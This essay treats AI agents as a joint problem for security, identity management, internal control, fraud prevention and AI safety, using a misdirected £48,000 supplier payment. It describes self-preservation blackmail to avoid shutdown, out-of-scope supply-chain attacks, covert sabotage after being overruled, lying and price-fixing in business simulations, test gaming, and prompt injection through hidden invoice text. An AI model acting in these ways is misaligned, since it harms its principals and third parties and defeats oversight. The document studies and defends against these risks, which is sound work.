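# AI agents as a shared problem of AI safety, cybersecurity, identity management, process control and fraud prevention

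## What does each field protect against, and why do AI agents fall under all of them?

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that plans and takes actions through tools with limited human supervision. It can log in to a company's systems, move data between them, write to people outside the company and spend the company's money, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

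Agents can therefore do kinds of harm that used to require a person, and several professions already work to prevent such harm. Security engineers keep attackers out of computer systems. Specialists in identity and access management decide who may use which system. Accountants and auditors build checks, called internal controls, into business processes. Fraud teams at banks work to stop payments based on deception. AI safety researchers, the newest group, study AI systems that do something other than what their makers and users wanted. Each group started from a different cause of harm, but with an agent, all of these causes can lead to the same action and may leave records that look the same.

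### From instruction to payment

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five partner agencies, lists the parts of an agent as a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes these parts as running in a loop of planning, acting, reflecting and improving. The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it, which engineers call scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions.

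Take a supplier-payment agent at a mid-sized company. It reads invoices and emails, updates supplier records and pays suppliers. A normal run goes like this:

1. A finance manager gives the instruction, say to pay every approved invoice that falls due this week. She may do this only once, with a timer that starts the agent every Thursday from then on.
2. The scaffolding gathers context: the instruction, new emails, the invoices, notes from earlier runs. All of it goes into the model's input as one long text.
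3. The model produces a plan and a first tool call, which is a short structured request, for example to look up a supplier's bank details.
4. The scaffolding carries out the call with the agent's credentials and adds the result to the model's input.
5. The model produces the next call in light of that result, and the loop continues until the bank has its payment orders and the manager has a summary.

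The company's records show that one Thursday the agent's account changed a packaging supplier's bank details and then sent £48,000 to the new bank account. The amount matches a genuine invoice, but the bank account does not belong to the supplier, who calls two weeks later to ask where the money is. Both actions are logged under the agent's credentials, and both are of a type the agent carries out every week.

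### Four causes of one payment

The invoice may have contained text hidden by a criminal, perhaps in white type on a white page, saying that the supplier had changed banks and its record needed updating before payment. The agent made the update. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text placed in its input as if its principal had written it. Security engineers call the general pattern the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper, illustrates this with a staff chatbot that reads the company wiki. An attacker hides a line about payroll in a page on setting up laptops, and the chatbot later emails the payroll file to an outside address. No firewall reacts, because the chatbot uses a legitimate email tool with valid credentials.

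Another possibility is that the agent did nothing that Thursday, and a thief who had found its token sent both requests. A token is the digital credential that an agent presents to a service to show what it may do. This is impersonation, acting under another's identity so that the record shows only that identity. *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a bearer token works for any person or program that gets hold of it, and that people often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

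A third possibility involves no criminal. The agent may have taken the account number from the wrong attachment. The six agencies note that language models quite often make mistakes and fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions. The agent may also have found a shortcut. Suppose the manager had told it to leave no invoice overdue, but the payment failed twice because the supplier's bank details were out of date. The agent then used the account of another company with a similar name, and the payment went through. Misalignment means that an agent pursues something other than what its principal intended, with no attacker involved. The agencies give the example of an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require a restart. According to *Securing Agentic AI*, misalignment can come from a misunderstood request or from undesired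 goals that imperfect training has left in the model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that agents can pursue goals in unintended ways if nobody has defined the goals clearly, according to a report on its interim advice in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*.

Finally, the agent may have done exactly what an authorised user asked. An accounts clerk, whose job includes telling the agent about changes to supplier records, told it that the packaging firm had moved to a new bank and gave his own account as the firm's new one.

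When the supplier calls, nobody knows yet which of these happened, but the company's next step depends on it. Issuing a new token locks out a thief but leaves the agent open to the next doctored invoice. Clearer instructions might prevent another shortcut but wouldn't stop the clerk.

### Five fields and their vocabulary

Cybersecurity protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems against people who have no right to them. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use, and the attack surface is all the places where an attacker can try. Defence in depth means using several overlapping protections, so that one failure does not expose the whole system. An agent enlarges the attack surface because its inbox becomes part of it, and anybody can send an email.

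Identity and access management starts with authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization, which decides whether to allow it. Much of the traffic comes from non-human identities, which are accounts or credentials that belong to software rather than a person. Saul (2026), who runs the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with security incidents, counts API keys (fixed codes that let one program call another), service accounts and delegation tokens among them. Delegation gives an agent part of a principal's authority and keeps both identities in the record, so an auditor can later see that the agent acted and for whom. Least privilege is the rule that an actor gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the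 US Department of Agriculture, applying the rule to his own access at a conference: "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

Internal control predates computers, and its best-known tool is separation of duties, splitting a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. For example, one employee enters a supplier's bank details, another approves the payment, and a third compares the bank statement with the books. Accountants also check that the order, proof of delivery and invoice agree before approving a payment. These checks catch both honest mistakes and theft. They rest on the expectation that two people will rarely make the same mistake and will not easily conspire.

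Fraud prevention deals with deception for gain, mostly at banks, card companies and online shops. Its specialists distinguish a payment that the customer never authorised from one that a fraudster tricked the customer into making. They compare each payment with the customer's usual amounts, payees, devices and hours. For purchases by agents, they have begun to use mandates, signed records of what a customer authorised an agent to buy or pay.

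AI safety researchers treat the AI system itself as a possible source of harm, even when everyone around it is honest and every password is secure. They test whether a system does what its principal intended, including in situations its developers did not foresee. The uptime agent is an example of what they call specification gaming, where a system meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats the purpose. They also worry that a system may behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

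| Field | Cause it was built for | Question | Assumption about the actor | What it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Hijacking by an outsider | Has anyone got in or tampered with the system? | Untampered software does what its code prescribes | Harm through valid access, with no intruder |
| Identity and access management | Impersonation | Who is asking, and may they? | An identified actor will answer for its acts | What the actor does with its access |
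| Internal control | Error and dishonest staff | Could one person do this alone? | People check each other independently | Several checks that all rest on one agent's output |
| Fraud prevention | Deceit for gain | Does this payment fit the customer? | Customers behave like people, in habits that a thief breaks | Losses from which nobody meant to gain |
| AI safety | Error and misalignment | Does the system do what its principal intended? | The system may itself be the source of harm | Stolen credentials and dishonest principals |

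The last column describes tendencies, and good practitioners in every field know something about the neighbouring ones. Official definitions still follow the old borders between fields. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint paper by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, introduces the "SI control incident". (SI stands for super intelligence, the term that a recent executive order requires US agencies to use in place of AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) A cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, whereas a control incident originates in the AI system itself, which takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary instructed and that get past the operator's limits. The paper's examples include unauthorised financial transactions. The agencies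 count a prompt injection as an instruction, so they do not treat an action that follows from one as the primary cause of a control incident.

In the £48,000 case, the definition probably fits if the agent copied in another company's account to clear an overdue invoice. Whether it fits a misread account number is more doubtful. It doesn't fit if the agent followed instructions from the doctored invoice or the clerk, or if a thief with a token needed no action by the agent. The definition therefore covers at most one of the four causes. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reduces the test to whether the agent departed from its assignment. That is a sensible way to decide what to repair in a model, but it helps less at the first phone call, when investigators have yet to find the cause.

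A co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes a similar complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He objects that the definition leaves out prompt injection and that the paper's list of layers to monitor omits identity, meaning the tokens and accounts through which a deployed agent acts. His company sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The paper is also mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, so some of what he wants added was outside its purpose. A company that runs a payment agent would still need to cover both prompt injection and identity.

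NIST may keep the division in its general guidance but put the two halves side by side. In the NIST presentation *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed one category for attacks on AI and another for AI misuse or malfunction. NIST is now considering a Part A and a possible Part B along those lines in its main incident response guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

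### Neither predictable nor accountable

Traditionally, companies tested their software and held people responsible for their actions. A conventional payment program applies the same rules to the same invoice every time, so a tester can check it before launch and an auditor can check it again a year later. An employee is less predictable, but she is bound by a contract and could lose her salary and reputation or be prosecuted if she commits fraud. Neither method was perfect, since programs have bugs and some embezzlers go unpunished, but both were good enough to build controls on.

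An agent weakens the first half because its behaviour varies. The six agencies say identical prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model's output, differences in the surrounding text or changes in the environment. Lazer and colleagues rate autonomy on a scale from level 0, where fixed inputs give fixed outputs, to level 4, where a system plans, acts and learns continuously and is hard to audit. The supplier-payment agent would be around level 3, for systems that plan and act with little oversight. Fisher and Galluzzo add that an agent with a broad instruction may try several routes to its goal, including some that use unexpected tools or data. It may even find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

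The threat of dismissal or prosecution does not deter an AI agent, because it has no salary or career to lose. A person has to be held responsible for what the agent does, but the records often do not show which person. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes how, when an agent works through an employee's account, the log may show that the account opened a system but not whether the employee or the agent did it. When several agents share a job, the records get longer and harder to follow.

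### The joint guidance of May 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026) sorts the risks of agents into five categories. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released it on 1 May 2026 with the National Security Agency and the cyber security authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs or someone else takes over its identity. In the agencies' scenario, which resembles the supplier-payment agent, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every step ran under a trusted identity.

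Design and configuration risks come from poor set-up, such as a customer-support agent that checks permissions when it starts and relies on the stored answer for the rest of the day. The agencies group misaligned goals, deception and unforeseen abilities under behaviour risks, along with manipulation by outsiders. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. For example, if one agent outputs a fabricated result and the next uses it as fact, the error spreads. Accountability risks arise when several agents approve payments or update records together and nobody can later establish which of them caused a mistake.

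The categories are based on where the weakness lies in the system, regardless of who or what causes the harm. Prompt injection and misalignment therefore share a category, although the October US paper, which CISA and the NSA also signed, separates them. No category is specific to the dishonest clerk. The closest example is an insider who asks a software-update agent to delete the firewall logs while it installs a patch, but unlike the clerk, that insider lacks the authority to make his request.

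The agencies advise organisations to handle agents within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. Agents run on ordinary hardware and software and communicate over ordinary networks, so least privilege, identity management, monitoring and incident response apply to them too. The agencies concede that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, and they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude sending £48,000 to a new account.

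### Reach and use

An anonymous commenter on the NIST post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. The comment carries little authority, but better sources express the same idea. According to MeriTalk, NIST's road map starts from the observation that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions. *Securing Agentic AI* calls for thinking "beyond conventional cybersecurity", but it also says that no current measure can guarantee that a model will withstand prompt injection, so classical security around the model is necessary. On that point it agrees with the six agencies.

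Narrower permissions can prevent much of what looks like misuse of legitimate access. Suppose the supplier-payment agent may pay up to £50,000 to any account in the supplier records and may also edit those records. The fraudulent payment then breaks no rule. If the company removes the agent's right to edit, the doctored invoice no longer works, the thief can do much less with the stolen token, and the clerk has to persuade a colleague to enter his account number.

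Access rules cannprevent every improper payment. An agent without editing rights can still pay an inflated invoice, or pay for goods that never arrived, and send the money to the right supplier's account. No access rule can express "pay only what the company owes", because the amount owed depends on facts outside the system, such as whether the goods reached the warehouse. Human clerks can make the same improper payments, so employers have also relied on references, supervision, second signatures and the prospect of dismissal. Several of these work only on someone who has something to lose.

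## Can an agent be managed like an employee who might do harm?

Employers have to trust people with money and records, and insider risk management limits the damage when someone abuses that trust. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or money. Most programmes cover dishonest staff, careless staff, and staff whose accounts a criminal has taken over. An AI agent also does its harm through access that someone gave it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a compromised agent as an insider threat, because it can leak data or disable defences while appearing to work normally. The comparison is harder to judge for an agent that nobody has attacked.

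### What employers do about insiders

A company that hires an accounts clerk checks her references and, for some jobs, her criminal record and debts. It gives her access only to the systems she needs. Monitoring software learns her usual hours, files and payment amounts and flags anything unusual, while her manager may notice resentment or money trouble. She knows that auditors visit, and that theft could lead to dismissal and perhaps prison. If she steals anyway, the company dismisses her and closes her accounts.

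Some of this is easier with the supplier-payment agent than with an employee. The company can revoke the agent's token within seconds, without a notice period or an employment tribunal. It can also log every tool call and, with some models, the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts, which is closer monitoring than most employers could carry out on a person or would want to.

Behaviour monitoring loses some of its usual signals when applied to agents. Working through the night isn't odd for an agent, and it has no private life that could show signs of trouble. Monitoring software also compares an employee with others in similar jobs. If the company's other agents run on the same model, they may share a fault, and the comparison will make that fault look normal.

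### The fraud triangle

The usual account of why trusted employees steal goes back to the American criminologist Donald Cressey, who interviewed imprisoned embezzlers for *Other People's Money* (1953). He left out people who had taken a job in order to steal, because he wanted to know how honest employees become embezzlers. He concluded that they did so when they had a financial problem they felt unable to share, saw that their position let them solve it secretly, and could keep thinking of themselves as honest, often by telling themselves they were only borrowing the money. Later writers on fraud drew these three conditions as a triangle of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation, and widened pressure to include such things as sales targets.

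Cressey had no comparison group of employees who had the same troubles but stayed honest, so the fraud triangle explains past thefts better than it predicts new ones. Auditors still use it because it suggests where to look for fraud and what an employer can change.

### Pressure from a goal

Pressures such as gambling debts can push an employee to do harm. An agent's nearest equivalents are a goal that it can't reach by permitted means and a threat to its continued operation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested both in *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). The study popularised the comparison with insiders, and its subtitle described language models as possible insider threats.

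TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes stress tests in simulated companies. Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models from several developers harmless business goals, access to company email and the freedom to send messages. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and would shut the model down that afternoon. Some models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Other scenarios tested whether models would leak secrets to a competitor or let an executive die. The blackmail stopped when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals.

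Anthropic acknowledged how artificial the scenario was. The researchers had put the incriminating facts where the model could hardly miss them and had closed off most of the milder responses. Because the situation was built to produce blackmail, the 96% rate can't be used to estimate how often a payment agent would do anything similar. The study did establish that a model could harm its own principal without an attacker or an instruction to do harm.

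According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mainly from the model's initial training on large amounts of text, and that later safety training failed to suppress it. Almost all of that safety training consisted of chat conversations without tools, so it prepared the models for chat rather than for work as agents.

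Anthropic's attempts to fix the problem also show that a model can score well on a test and still misbehave in other situations. Training a model on examples in which it resisted temptations very similar to those in the test reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included deliberation about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a user facing a dilemma, did equally well despite being less similar to the test. Training on artificial temptations brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but the model misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training. Anthropic says that its audits can't yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

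### Opportunity and the limits of a task

The concept of opportunity applies to agents with little change. An actor without access to the payment system can't misuse it, whatever the actor's reasons. But agents can find opportunities their principals never meant to offer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this in September 2026. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to break into a named target on a list of permitted networks, which did not include the public internet. According to notes given to the model, all earlier attempts had failed, and an internet connection appeared to be open by accident. The researchers tested whether the model would attack outsiders without being asked to, in particular through a supply-chain attack,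 which here meant slipping malicious code into public software that the target might use.

The team wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with another AI model simulating the computers and people involved. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, although it faced fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model got past an early stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

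AISI measured these rates after switching off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the rates do not describe the product customers use. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have stopped much of the activity. OpenAI says that in its own alignment evaluations, Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because AISI looked for one specific kind of misconduct in situations likely to bring it out.

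Clearer instructions made the most severe form of attack much less common. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to trouble in early testing, Astra carried out such an attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. A company could easily take the same precaution with its payment agent, but a rate of 4 in 49 is still far too high for an agent that pays suppliers every week.

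Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs in those ten scenarios. It always received the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs. The two older models never asked. An agent that asks first gives its employer a chance to refuse, as an employee would, provided that somebody reads the request.

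### Rationalisation in writing

Cressey had to reconstruct embezzlers' excuses from interviews, but many AI models write out their reasoning as they work. In the AISI runs, Astra sometimes classified a target as out of scope in its reasoning and then attacked it anyway. Its stated reasons, which any fraud examiner would recognise, included that the attack was harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it and that no other route was left.

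It is less clear that these sentences play the role of rationalisation in Cressey's account, where it had to come before the theft and make it possible. Souly and colleagues point out that the model may have given a justification that didn't cause its behaviour. A monitoring team can still use such text as a warning sign, so long as it doesn't treat the absence of such text as proof of good conduct.

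### Deterrence and its missing counterpart

Deterrence requires someone who expects a penalty and wants to avoid it. The obvious penalty for an agent is shutdown or replacement, but in the 2025 blackmail scenario the threat of shutdown helped cause the blackmail. An employer who wrote "you will be replaced if you break the rules" into an agent's instructions might improve its behaviour or make it worse, and would have to test the instruction to find out.

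Training comes closer to deterrence, since developers can reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour until the model changes. But it is more like schooling than the threat of prison, because it happens before the agent starts the job. The company that rents the model usually has no part in training, so it has to rely on deterring people. For example, a finance manager who must answer for the agent's payments has a reason to configure it carefully.

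### One hire, thousands of copies

A dishonest clerk is one employee at one company, but a flaw in a payment agent's model is present in every copy that every customer runs. Suppose the model misdirects one payment in a thousand because it misreads a certain invoice layout. If a thousand companies each make 2,000 payments a month with it, 2,000 payments will be misdirected each month, and a criminal who discovers the layout can use it against all of the companies. Asking a second copy to check the first may not help, because the second copy has the same flaw.

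Dismissal also works differently for an agent. A company can switch the agent off, but if it starts a new one on the same model with the same instructions, it has in effect rehired the same worker. But a developer that repairs the model can repair every copy, much faster than an employer could correct a bad habit in a thousand clerks.

Copies of one model don't all act alike, however. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 assist a fictional founder who was closing his company. Files on his laptop showed a $35,000 transfer to him personally, and a lawyer had written that nobody should tell investors what they would receive until she had approved the figure. In one run, the agent sent 11 investors a notice with the unapproved figure, drafted a reply that left out the transfer and, at the founder's request, removed the transfer from the asset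 record. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then found stronger evidence and warned the lawyer and the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. The copies share a set of tendencies, and a company needs to know how often each one appears.

### Misconduct that benefits the employer

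The founder's agent harmed investors on the founder's behalf. Insider risk programmes are weak against this kind of harm because they mostly look for harm to the employer. In several simulations, agents cheat other people to make money for the business they run.

In Vending-Bench, a test by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, a model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending-machine business. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and answers customers, and its score is the final bank balance. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than its rivals while avoiding paying refunds and coordinating prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* adds that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all formed price cartels and lied about refunds. Opus 4.8 did not lie about refunds and fixed prices less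 often, but it also performed worse as a business.

The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model, Fable 5, invented a competing offer to pressure a supplier. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Claude Opus 5 then fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

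TechRepublic connects this conduct with a record average balance of $11,182, but the Japanese site TechFeed attributes the record to a version of the game in which Opus 5 ran its business alone. In a separate contest against other agents, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with $7,400. TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. A model can do well on its developer's tests and still behave badly in a game scored only on money.

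Vending-Bench is a simulation with an unusually blunt goal, and some of the conduct in it, such as bluffing a supplier about a rival quote, is common among human buyers. But real companies also tell their staff to control costs, and a payment agent whose only target is to keep costs down has a similar reason to delay a refund. The delay would make its employer's accounts look better, and the complaint would come from outside the company.

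### Evaluation as vetting

Developers test a model in simulated situations before releasing it, and outside bodies such as AISI sometimes do the same. These pre-deployment evaluations are the closest equivalent to vetting a job applicant, and they are much better at measuring how often misconduct occurs. AISI's 100 scenarios, run five times each, are roughly like putting a candidate through 500 difficult working days and counting how often she steals, which an employer can't do.

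Evaluations can also end in rejection. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that OpenAI dropped the model's planned October release because of its own tests. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation and on accurately telling users what work it had done. A company hiring accountants would reject a candidate on the same grounds.

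The company learns less from a pass, because the developer examined the model, perhaps on writing code or finding security holes, while the company will run it with its own tools, instructions and supplier records. A pass is like a good reference from a different kind of job. In September 2026 OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

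A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Job applicants know when an employer is vetting them and behave accordingly, which is why employers rely on records that an applicant can't easily alter. A model has no employment history on the day of its release, so evaluators depend on how it behaves in tests. The six agencies warn that agents may change that behaviour to do well in an evaluation.

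The evidence doesn't consistently show that models behave better, or worse, when they think they are being tested. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. A tester who saw only the second group would have thought the model much safer than it was. The AISI team suspects that the simulated setting made some of Astra's attacks more likely, because the model sometimes cited it as a reason to go ahead. In another experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged its work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it had written that this might be a test, and in 4 of the other 8, but these are too few runs to show any effect.

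It is difficult to hide a test from an agent. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. It can also be dangerous for an agent to believe that nothing is real. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had access to the open internet although their instructions described a simulation with no internet access.

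A company can add a probation period of its own. It might run the payment agent on last year's invoices, mixed with a few planted problems, and let it propose payments that a person sends. This tests the agent in its actual job, and the material looks realistic because most of it is real. The trial can't show how the agent would respond to a temptation that nobody thought to plant.

### Error, gaming and deception

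Even without an attacker, the £48,000 could have gone astray through error, specification gaming like that of the uptime agent, or deliberate deception. Deception here means giving the principal a false impression when the agent's own reasoning or actions show that it had the correct information.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | What it tells the manager | What an insider risk programme can see |
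|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Copies an account number from the wrong attachment | That it paid the supplier, with nothing in its reasoning to contradict this | A payment to a new account, but no sign of intent |
| Specification gaming | Pays a company with a similar name to clear an overdue invoice | That no invoice is overdue, as its instructions required | Little, if it watches only the target |
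| Deliberate deception | Identifies the account as another company's and pays it anyway | That the account belongs to the supplier | A conflict between the report and the log, if someone compares them |

Gaming is the hardest of these for an insider risk programme to notice, because the figures managers watch look good. It is also common, at least in tests. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

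Deception at least leaves a contradiction that someone can find. In the scenario that led to the Gemini sabotage, a research agent at a fictional AI project had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project lead had overruled it and restricted where it could post. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change once, and the other ten models never did. Many of those ten interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7. The researchers had refined the scenario on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the counts don't rank the models fairly.

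An insider risk specialist would recognise the story of an employee who objects, loses the argument, has some privileges withdrawn and then secretly damages the work. The warning signs were in the project's chat history. In the run Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, the agent's summary presented the job as routine, and the project lead uncovered the deception by asking specific questions about unreported changes. A finance manager could ask a payment agent similar questions, such as which bank details it had changed that week, and check its answers against records from the bank and the supplier system.

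### Does the comparison need motives?

Many people object to describing agents in human terms. They argue that resentment, temptation and dishonesty are human states, and that a language model produces text resembling what people write in those states. In their view, calling an agent an insider encourages managers to look for a character behind the output, and perhaps to trust the agent because it sounds loyal. The six agencies word this carefully, referring to actions "that humans would interpret as sycophantic or deceptive".

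The usual reply is that controls depend only on how the agent behaves. A payment limit blocks a £60,000 transfer whether the agent was greedy, confused or following a pattern in its training data. Souly and colleagues reason similarly about Astra. They count its attacks as a failure to follow instructions because the attacks broke the limits of the exercise, whether or not the model thought it was in a simulation. Even the idea of pressure can apply to an agent without an inner life, if pressure means a condition under which harmful acts become more frequent. The 2025 researchers could measure that by removing the threat and counting the harmful acts again.

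The reply works well for access limits and logs. It works less well when the company has to decide what to repair, because the same behaviour can have different causes. Lynch and colleagues therefore try to establish whether a model missed the harm or recognised it and went ahead, by examining what information it had, which alternatives were open to it, what it wrote in its reasoning and how it behaved when they changed the scenario slightly. This does not require a theory of machine feelings. Better instructions may be enough for an agent that overlooked a lawyer's note, but an agent that read the note, described the problem correctly and carried on needs limits that do not depend on its cooperation.

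## Can ordinary security engineering contain an agent that reads hostile text?

Security engineers can set limits that don't depend on an agent's cooperation. But some of their defences against hostile text, such as an instruction to ignore suspicious invoices, work only if a model judges the text correctly. The supplier-payment agent can't avoid reading hostile text, so its company needs to know which defences depend on the model's judgement.

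### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older problem that engineers know how to solve. Many websites look up information by sending a database a command in SQL, the standard language for databases. If a supplier portal pastes whatever a visitor types into such a command, a visitor who types a company name followed by another command may get the database to run that command too. Engineers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with a blank where the company name belongs, and send the name separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so it treats anything the visitor typed as a name.

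David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that this remedy has no equivalent for language models. A model only predicts how its input text continues, and nothing in its processing marks the manager's request as a command and the supplier's invoice as data. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to give priority to the manager's words or by putting markers around the invoice. But these measures only influence the model's prediction, and the attacker's text influences it too. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. His argument concerns current models and doesn't rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart.

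OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, puts prompt injection at the top of its list for applications built on language models. It also has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which begins with hijacked goals and includes misused tools, abused privileges, poisoned memory and rogue agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agentic list came too late to influence the working draft of the EU's cybersecurity standard for AI.

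### The confused deputy

The pattern behind prompt injection is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time to outside users. These users shared a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also ask it for debugging output and name a file to receive it.

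The same directory held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output to it. The request to open the file came from the compiler, which had permission to write in that directory, so the operating system allowed it. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

No component had malfunctioned. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, its user and its own permission for the directory, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file. The obvious repairs didn't work. Banning writes to the directory would have blocked people with legitimate reasons to write there, and banning the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. The engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more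 than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and someone without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

The doctored invoice follows the same pattern:

1. The company lets the agent edit supplier records, because suppliers sometimes change banks.
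2. The finance manager asks the agent to pay this week's invoices.
3. A criminal with no access to the supplier records emails an invoice. Hidden text in it says that the packaging supplier has a new account and gives the number.
4. The agent asks the database to change the supplier's account number.
5. The database checks whether the agent may edit the record. It may, so the change goes through, and the agent sends £48,000 to the new account.

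The database has no information about where the account number came from. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

At Tymshare, a programmer could find the line of code that opened the wrong file, but the payment agent has no such line because the model decides what to do with the account number while it is working. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's remedy still helps if the company applies it to the tools. Besides taking away the agent's right to edit supplier records, the company can give it a payment tool that accepts only a reference to an approved supplier, not an account number, so that a confused model cannot pay anyone else.

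### Limits that hold whatever the model does

A sandbox is a closed environment that gives a program access only to what its operator has put inside. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a web research agent whose browser starts without any saved logins, so that a malicious page can't use the agent to get into its user's accounts. A company could run the payment agent on a machine with no access to payroll or personnel files, so that a hijacked agent couldn't reach them. But the sandbox needs an opening for every tool the agent uses, including its connection to the bank, so it wouldn't protect the £48,000.

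Controls on outbound connections determine which outside addresses a program can reach. If the payment agent can connect only to the bank and the accounting service, it can't upload contracts to a criminal's server. An agent can also leak stolen data by writing it into a web address that it opens. Meta suggests letting an AI travel agent open only addresses it received from trusted sources, not ones it composed. Email is harder to control because the payment agent has to write to suppliers. The staff chatbot in *Securing Agentic AI* sent the payroll file through a legitimate email tool. The company would also have to limit recipients, for instance to addresses already in its supplier records.

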